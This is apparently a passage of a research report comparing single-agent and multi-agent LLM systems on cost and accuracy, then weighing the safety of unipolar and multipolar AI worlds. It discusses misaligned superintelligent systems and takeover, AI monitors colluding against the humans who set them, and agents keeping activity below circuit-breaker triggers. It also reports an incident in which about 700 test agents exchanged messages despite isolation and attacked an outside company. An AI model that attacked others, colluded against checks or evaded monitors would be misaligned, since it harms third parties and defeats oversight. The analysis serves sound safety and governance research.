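The systems' total computing budgets were also unequal, although the study reports that all of them averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The single agent and the centralised team succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent achieved about three times as much success per 1,000 tokens. The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, presumably to read and write messages. That extra computing may explain part of the gain in financial analysis. It also makes the losses in planning look worse, since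 the teams failed more often despite using more tokens.

### Thinking alone, voting and debating

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more tightly. They gave each system the same number of thinking tokens, which a model writes while working towards an answer, and a team had to divide these among its members. They tested four models (Qwen3-30B, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) and five team designs on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

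The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for any useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across models and question sets, and the best team, which used debate, averaged 38.0%. The control on token use was imperfect for the Gemini models, because a single agent tended to stop reasoning long before it had used its budget, while a team made several calls and produced more visible reasoning. That imbalance would have favoured the teams.

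There is a theoretical argument for the same result. Let Y be the right decision on an insurance claim, C the complete file, and M the messages that other agents write after reading the file. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent with the whole file could write the messages for itself, so it can't be worse off than an agent that sees only the messages. The inequality assumes a perfect reader. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when this happens. If the file is 900 pages long, three agents that read 300 pages each may notice more than one agent that reads everything.

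An owner can also have several copies of a model answer the same question separately and use the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared this method with teams designed by software, on reasoning tests and on web research. The software-designed teams consistently did worse, although they cost up to ten times as much. Teams designed by experts did better than the software-designed ones and gave better value, so some of the failure came from poor design.

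Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies with 516 team configurations. One of them shows how the choice of rival can reverse a conclusion. Over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the accuracies were:

- one agent answering once: 67.0%
- five agents debating: 71.5%
- a vote among the same five agents' answers from before the debate: 74.7%

The debate seems to add about 4.5 points over a single answer. But voting on the five answers the owner already had before the debate would have used less computation and been about three points more accurate. Across all nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than alternatives that voted or had a matched budget. The reanalysis draws on some of the same experiments, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, so this evidence isn't wholly separate.

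These researchers classify voting as a single-agent method because the copies never exchange messages, but a planner who counts instances would record five agents. The voting results are therefore evidence against conversation between copies, and they don't settle how many copies an owner should run.

Messages can add information only if the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle called Hidden Profile, which gives each agent only some of the clues, so the agents need each other to solve it. Even after debating, they did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. The test used one open-weight model, and better models may share clues more successfully.

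### With a customer in the conversation

None of these tasks involves a customer. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. They ran 7,950 conversations with six models from three families. The team of agents had a coordinator that talked to the customer, one agent that used the database and one that advised on company policy.

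The team was allowed more computing than the single agent, up to four times the amount that covered three quarters of the single agent's conversations. Thirteen pairings of a model with a company passed the basic technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in one. In the main analysis, which covered 12 of the 13 pairings, the team did worse by an average of 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. Including the simulated customer, the team cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much in dollars as the single agent.

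Two pairings were clearly below the 45% threshold, where a team should help, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. About three quarters of the overall loss came from conversations where the team ran out of budget, so Yang and Shi also removed the budget limit for three pairings with weak single agents. The team at best tied the single agent, and in one of those ties it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

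Service conversations are hard for a team of agents because the customer reveals the problem bit by bit. The coordinator can't divide the work in advance, and it has to make a new plan after each answer, which uses up the budget.

But the team's coordinator couldn't see the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used. Only about a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written, and many named tools that didn't exist. Showing it the descriptions raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with that fix. The 28-point gap is best read as the effect of one badly informed coordinator. Using a different simulated customer also turned the tied pairing into a ten-point win for the team.

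In a further check, one agent planned and reviewed its own work the way the team did, under the same ceiling. In one of the low-scoring telephone pairings, it succeeded in 36% of conversations, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team, so the extra planning did no harm when one agent did all of it. But this agent could see the tool descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the team's loss came from dividing the work and how much from hiding the tools.

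### From 25 agents to a million

The more agents share a fixed budget, the less each can do, and messages make the squeeze tighter. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of reasoning turns a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents. If 4,800 reasoning tokens were divided evenly among those turns, the single agent would have about 670 per turn and the ten agents about 30. The researchers conclude that teams of more than three or four agents have too little reasoning per turn. But in their own test with up to nine agents, teams built on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving until they had seven.

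In business, an owner can respond by using fewer agents. Somebody who simulates a society can't, because a single large agent is no substitute for a town. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, treats such simulations as one of the main uses of agents that interact with each other. Suppose a researcher can spend 100 million tokens on each simulated day (an invented figure):

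| Simulated people | Tokens per person per day | Possible pairs | What each person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 million | 300 | Remember past events, plan the day and hold long conversations |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 499,500 | Hold a few short conversations |
| 1 million | 100 | About 500 billion | Choose from a short list of actions |

A hundred tokens is roughly 75 words, and it has to cover what the agent reads as well as what it writes. Conversation becomes unaffordable even sooner. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates the cost of a debate in units of one independent answer:

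cost = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the length of an answer as a share of the question and answer together. With two rounds and r equal to one half, 25 agents use as much computation as 350 independent answers, or 14 answers per agent. A million agents use as much as about 500 billion answers, or 500,000 per agent. A large simulation therefore has to limit how many other agents each agent hears from.

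The researcher can also save tokens by giving most simulated people fixed rules, or by using one model call to decide for a whole group. If 1,000 people share each decision, a simulation of a million people has only 1,000 decision-makers, each with 100,000 tokens. That is the same number of decision-makers as in the middle row of the table, although the population looks a thousand times larger.

Which version is better depends on the question. If one driver in 1,000 has an accident on a given day, a town of 25 drivers averages one every 40 days, too few to learn much about claims. A million drivers average 1,000 accidents a day, and very simple agents may be enough to estimate the total, as with the ants whose average behaviour followed a simple equation. A researcher studying how one dispute with an insurer escalates over several weeks would instead need a few agents that can remember what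 the other side said.

Cheaper computing eases the trade-off, but slowly. A million agents as elaborate as the original 25 would need 40,000 times the budget. If the cost of reaching a given quality kept falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for 2024 and 2025, the original budget would cover the million agents in about four and a half to six and a half years.

### What changes with many owners

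The experiments comparing teams with single agents all concern one owner who wants one job done. They help the insurer decide how to organise its claims department, but not predict how many outside agents it will deal with. For the claims department, a single agent looks like the better starting point unless the work splits naturally or the files are too long for one agent.

Most of the agents in a "cheap and many" world would never work as a team. If 10,000 households each have an agent that books trains and disputes bills, those agents have separate jobs and don't need a coordinator. Their owners wouldn't care that no team of them could match a frontier model on a hard problem.

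Agents with different owners also can't merge, even when merging would be more efficient. One agent with access to both sides' files might settle an insurance claim faster than separate agents for the insurer and the policyholder. But each side wants an agent that works only for it, and each has facts it wants to keep private. The inequality that favours a single agent assumes the agent has access to all the information, which competing owners won't allow. The number of agents in such a market depends on how many parties want their own.

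The tests are also short. A benchmark question or a service call ends within minutes or hours, and the agents then forget each other. In an economy, the same agents may deal with each other for years. They could learn whom to trust or find a useful division of labour, but they could also accumulate mistakes that no short test would reveal.

The teams in these studies also worked from written instructions or software-generated designs, so the experiments show how well general-purpose models cooperate when put in a team. Models trained as a team, which Epoch AI expects developers to build, might do better. To test this, researchers would have to give a trained team and a single agent the same budget, and let copies of the single agent vote.

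## Which world is safer?

An owner who chooses between a team of agents and a single agent wants the work done well and cheaply, but the arrangement that suits the owner may not be the safest for other people. Some writers who compare the safety of different worlds consider an extreme case, in which AI systems become far more capable than humans and some are *misaligned*, meaning that their goals conflict with human interests. Others study more ordinary problems, such as agents that overload a shared service or keep prices high.

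### A tenth of many or all of one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligent systems would be safer than one. They suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can act as our advocates.

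Even if only a tenth of AI systems were aligned, that could be enough to protect people, for two reasons. Aligned systems may need only a critical mass, which could be well short of a majority. Humans could also join coalitions with systems that don't share their values, as small states do to gain influence in international politics.

How well this works depends on the size of the critical mass, which they don't estimate. The table shows the chance of reaching it if each system's alignment is independent of the others':

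| Share of systems that must be aligned | 1 system | 10 systems | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost zero |

With many systems, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to 10%. That is enough if humanity needs 5%, but if it needs 30%, relying on a single system gives better odds.

Independence is an even bigger assumption. Developers copy each other's training methods, so a method that fails to align one company's system will probably fail at other companies too. If the 100 systems are all instances of one model, they are aligned or misaligned together, so humanity's chance stays at 10% however many are running. More variety among the systems would reduce this problem but make it harder to align them all with the same technique.

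Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein single out lasting conflict as the danger in a world of several systems. The systems could fight a long war that none of them wins, and humanity could die as a bystander even if many of them were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such a war is likely enough, it would be safer to take the one-time gamble on a single system.

With ten systems and the 65% chance from the table, several systems are still safer than one unless conflict kills everybody in more than about 85% of the cases that would otherwise have ended well. The margin is much smaller if developers are good at alignment. If each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, a single system gives humanity a 90% chance of a good outcome, and a risk of fatal conflict above 10% makes several systems worse. The argument for several systems is therefore strongest for people who expect alignment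 to fail most of the time.

Humanity could also avoid the choice by deciding never to build power-seeking systems or by learning to detect and disable them. More developers would make both harder, so a policy that encourages competition to get several systems could make it more likely that somebody builds a dangerous one.

### One, a few or almost unlimited numbers

In a January 2026 essay presented as highly speculative, Millidge distinguishes two kinds of world with several AI systems. In an *oligopoly*, a few distinct AIs compete in a fairly stable balance. In the other, an almost unlimited number of AIs trade and compete as a population.

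If one system will dominate, its developer has to get the system's goals right on the first attempt, because nobody can correct them afterwards. This makes racing very dangerous, because a developer that stops to check its work may lose to one that doesn't. If no system can dominate, a developer that comes second loses only some market share, and everyone can learn from a flawed system before building the next. Millidge considers this a large advantage. The techniques that make today's language models behave reasonably well came from years of trial and error, and researchers in 2015 would hardly have known where to begin developing them.

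In an oligopoly, coalitions keep any one system from taking over. The strongest system might beat any single rival, but it couldn't beat several at once. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization, in which players unite against whoever is growing fastest and usually end up in two evenly matched blocs. In those games, however, the two blocs then stay at war indefinitely. So the coalitions that prevent a takeover may also produce the lasting conflict that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein fear.

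A world with almost unlimited numbers of AIs could contain a rogue system, as society contains criminals, if most AIs were aligned and attack wasn't much easier than defence. The greater danger is that competition gradually erodes the AIs' good values. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. The first reinvests everything and doubles each year. The second spends a tenth of its gains on helping people, so it grows by 90% a year. After 50 years the helpful group has only 7% of the resources, and after 100 years it has 0.6%. The people it helps might still be very rich, because 0.6% of an enormous economy is a lot, but they would be safe only as long as the other group respected property it could easily take.

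AIs' values could also drift without competition. The AIs would keep learning from each other, and even random changes to their goals would mostly lead away from human values, because only a small share of possible goals are good for humans.

Strong computer security that stops a misaligned AI from disabling its rivals also stops an aligned AI from disabling misaligned ones. Many measures that protect us from a single bad system therefore make a world of several systems more likely, whether or not that world is safer.

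### The dangers of a single controller

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that also promotes the Foresight Institute's grants for decentralised AI, compares the risks of the two extremes. It lists four for a multipolar world:

- many people get access to technology for biological and cyber attacks
- individual systems keep trying to take over
- people who follow their own interests leave everyone worse off, and nobody can make them coordinate
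- the US loses its chance to secure its values worldwide before rivals such as China catch up

It lists seven for a unipolar one:

- one set of values becomes permanent
- the controlling institution stagnates
- ruthless people compete for its top positions
- one accident or attack can bring down the whole system
- fewer people test the AI, so it can deceive them more easily
- rivals attack first to prevent a takeover
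- centralised rule has often led to totalitarianism and abuse

The essay suggests that the multipolar world may be the lesser evil. Its longer list of risks for the unipolar world, seven in all, is weak evidence for that, since one engineered pandemic could do more harm than decades of stagnation. Most of the seven come from having one controller, and the number of AI systems hardly affects them. A company that ran a million agents for a single principal could make its values permanent, stagnate and attract ruthless managers as easily as one that ran a single giant agent. The risk that rivals attack first is highest before anyone dominates, so it is really an objection to trying to create a unipolar world.

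### Agents that each work but fail together

Agents don't need to be superintelligent to cause harm as a group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a group can fail, depending on its members' goals and whether we want them to cooperate.

The first is *miscoordination*, in which agents share a goal but can't achieve it together. In one experiment, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule for letting an emergency vehicle pass, which is to pull over to the right, and another on the Indian rule, which is to pull over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies without this training failed in only two. Each scene had two agents, so the failures weren't caused by having many agents.

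In *conflict*, agents have different goals and miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which groups of language models manage a shared fishing lake, a common pasture or industrial pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In a simulation of eight countries run by AI agents, all five models tested showed some escalation, even when the countries began on neutral terms. These results come from models that are now old.

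*Collusion* is cooperation where we want competition. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, and this raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Collusion also threatens several AI safety methods in which one AI checks another's work, because these fail if the two cooperate against the humans who set up the check.

More capable agents should be better at avoiding miscoordination, because they can explain their plans and predict each other. But the same skills could make conflict and collusion worse, since they also help agents threaten rivals or quietly keep prices high.

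Similarity has mixed effects too. If two copies of a model must choose between cooperating and betraying each other, each might reason that the other will make the same choice, so both should cooperate. Some decision theorists think this reasoning is sound. It could keep two copies that work for rival companies out of a damaging fight, but it could also lead them to set the same high price without communicating.

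The taxonomy also includes seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures. Hammond and colleagues don't sort them by number and similarity, so the last two columns here are inferences:

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | If there are more agents | If the agents are more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents deceive or misread each other because they know different things | Grows | Probably shrinks, because they can predict each other |
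| Network effects | A small change in some agents or links changes the whole group | Grows if they are connected | Grows, because they share flaws |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour | Grows if they compete | Probably shrinks, because there is less variety to select from |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a runaway loop | Grows if they are connected | Grows, because they react in the same way |
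| Commitment and trust | Agents can't rely on each other's promises | Grows | Probably shrinks |
| Emergent agency | The group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Grows if they work together | Unclear: they share goals more easily but add fewer new skills |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use groups of agents or spread from one to the next | Grows | Grows, because one trick works on all |

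Four of the entries in the third column are conditional. For example, ten trading agents in the same market can start a runaway loop, but a thousand household agents that never interact can't. Similarity between agents also makes some factors worse and others better, so a regulator who required everyone to use different models would reduce the risk of shared flaws but might cause more misunderstandings and broken deals.

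Hammond and colleagues almost entirely leave out the benefits of having many agents, such as wider access and greater robustness, so their taxonomy can't show that a multipolar world is more dangerous than a unipolar one. It is still a useful checklist for a multipolar world.

### When smarter agents make a queue worse

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied agents competing for something scarce, such as charging points for electric cars. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try using a resource that had room for between one and six of them. They knew how many had tried in recent rounds, but not how many places there were. If too many tried, the system overloaded. An agent won a point for getting in when there was room or for staying out of an overload, and lost a point otherwise.

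Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, each agent tossed a weighted coin. The others used very small language models and added features such as a mix of different models, learning from wins and losses, and a tendency to form groups. "Intelligence" in the title mostly refers to these features rather than to model size.

The best population depended on the number of places divided by the number of agents. When this ratio was clearly above one half, mixed models that learned almost never overloaded the system. When it was below one half, the coin-tossers did best. The turning point stayed at about one half in checks with 11 and 15 agents. For a city with electric cars, this would mean:

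| Cars | Charging points | Points per car | Population with fewer overloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.71 | Mixed models that learn |
| 7 | 2 | 0.29 | Coin-tossers |
| 15 | 5 | 0.33 | Coin-tossers |

The last row has more cars but still five charging points. The software that worked well for seven cars is now the wrong choice, although the cars themselves are the same.

Agents that learn from the same history start to move together. When places were scarce, the worst population was the one whose agents learned and all used the same model, because all seven could form a single group. Johnson measures the possible swing in demand by squaring the size of each group and adding the results. One group of seven gives 49, while groups of three, three and one give 19. Letting the mixed models form groups therefore reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points when there were two places, though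 it made things slightly worse when there were plenty.

Individual owners might not notice the problem. With only one place, the population that formed groups overloaded the system in about 92% of rounds, yet some of its agents won 84% of the time. They must have won mostly by staying out while others collided, which earns points in a game but would leave an owner's car uncharged.

The coin-tossers had an important advantage because Johnson set their coin to match the ratio of places to agents. With two places for seven agents, each agent tried two sevenths of the time, so average demand equalled supply. None of the other populations was tuned this way. Even so, the coin-tossers would overload a two-place system in about 32% of rounds. A city that knew the ratio could do better than either population by giving each car a time slot, so the experiment is most relevant where no central scheduler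 can reach the agents, such as medical devices that share a radio channel and can't depend on an internet connection.

It is less clear whether larger models would do better. Johnson reports that the more capable models did worse in a companion study where GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game. In the main experiment, separate code put the agents into groups, so the experiment doesn't show that they would form groups by themselves.

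### Seven hundred out of 1,200

In July 2026, AI agents in a test run by OpenAI attacked an outside company. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they had been exchanging messages.

If each agent had made its own decision with a 58% chance of joining, we would expect about 700 to join, so we can't conclude from that number alone that the agents influenced each other. The messages are better evidence that their decisions weren't independent, but we can't determine from a single incident how much of this was due to the messages and how much to similar training or a shared task.

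A planner who thought that each agent had a 1% chance of misbehaving, independently of the others, would have prepared for about 12 attackers. Whether the 1% or the assumption of independence was wrong, the plan would have been far too small. The incident also shows that developers have to check that agents are kept apart, because the isolation that made independence seem reasonable had already failed.

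It also matters for the critical-mass argument. About 500 agents didn't join the attack, but agents that stay out of an attack don't necessarily protect anyone from it. In a world of many systems, humanity's advocates would have to be willing and able to stop the others.

### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues are more hopeful about large numbers of agents. They think a network of agents may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because regulators can observe and slow down exchanges between agents, while the reasoning inside one model is hard to inspect. They propose four layers of protection: rules built into the market where agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and laws that apply from outside. Some of the safeguards would affect the insurer like this:

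| Safeguard | How it works | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled channels | Agents can reach the outside world only through monitored connections, and people approve important actions | The claims agent can propose a large payment but can't send it |
| Circuit breaker | The market slows down or pauses when activity rises suspiciously fast | A sudden flood of identical claims stops until somebody has looked at it |
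| Fee per interaction | Each message or trade costs a tiny amount | A policyholder's agent can't send the same appeal a million times for free |
| Bond | An agent deposits money before risky work and loses it if it behaves badly | A garage's agent pays for a false invoice |
| Safety certificate | Certified agents can charge more | The insurer pays extra for an agent that has passed tests |
| Limits on power | Taxes or inspections apply to any agent or owner that gathers too much computing power | A vendor can't quietly take over the whole claims market |

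The fee shows how such rules can target large numbers. At one cent per message, an ordinary agent that sends 100 messages a day pays $1 a day, and one that sends a million pays $10,000. But a giant agent that sends a single very harmful message pays one cent, so the fee offers little protection in a world of few agents.

Certificates address a different problem, which is that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. Without some reward, careful agents would lose customers to careless ones. This is a version of the competition Millidge worries about, and a price premium for certified agents could offset it if buyers trust the certificates.

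Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one safeguard to be enough, so they rely on several layers. They acknowledge that this works only if the layers fail for mostly unrelated reasons. If each of four layers misses 10% of attacks, and the misses are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If the layers all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. That could happen if the trading agents, the AI judge checking their work and the AI monitor watching for trouble all ran on the same model. The researchers want independent organisations to supply the judges, but two such organisations can still rent the same model.

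Human approval has limits too, because agents could make more requests than people have time to read. Agents may also learn to keep their activity just below the level that triggers a circuit breaker, so the researchers suggest keeping some triggers secret. Many of these safeguards don't exist yet in usable form.

The most serious difficulty is that somebody has to run the market. Whoever controls the register of agents and the power to stop them could use both to take over the market, and the researchers warn that a company, a government or a group of AIs might capture this central infrastructure. Safeguards meant for a world of many agents could then lead to control by a single party, which having many agents was supposed to prevent.

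*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests ways to rely less on a central authority. One model is seL4, the core of an operating system, in which each component can use only the parts of the computer it has permission to use. Mathematicians can prove the separation holds, and vehicles that used seL4 withstood attacks in a trial for DARPA, the American military research agency. The essay also describes agents that read each other's code before making a deal to check whether the other will keep its promise, which could make a central enforcer less necessary. But two pricing agents could use the same method to collude, by checking that neither would undercut the other.

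### Number, concentration, similarity and connection

People who disagree about which world is safer are often talking about different properties of it. The number of agents is only one of these, and few of the arguments depend on it alone:

| Claim | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Agents overload charging points, websites or courts | Number, compared with capacity |
| Competition wears away good values | Number of independent competitors, and how hard they compete |
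| One set of values becomes permanent | Concentration |
| A coalition can stop the strongest system | Concentration: power has to be spread fairly evenly |
| Some systems will be aligned even if others aren't | Similarity: the systems have to differ |
| One flaw or trick defeats every agent or safeguard | Similarity |
| An error or attack spreads from agent to agent | Connection |
| Sellers keep prices high without an agreement | Concentration and similarity, and whether they can see each other's prices |

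These properties can change separately. If the 500 firms that rent one model doubled their 10,000 copies of it, they would double the load on every website the agents use, but the chance that any of the agents were aligned would stay at, for example, 10%. If half the firms instead switched to a second developer's model with the same 10% chance of being aligned, the load would stay the same, and the chance that at least one of the two models was aligned would rise to as much as 19%. If all the agents could also message each other, a misaligned half might recruit or attack the other half, which would undo some of that gain.
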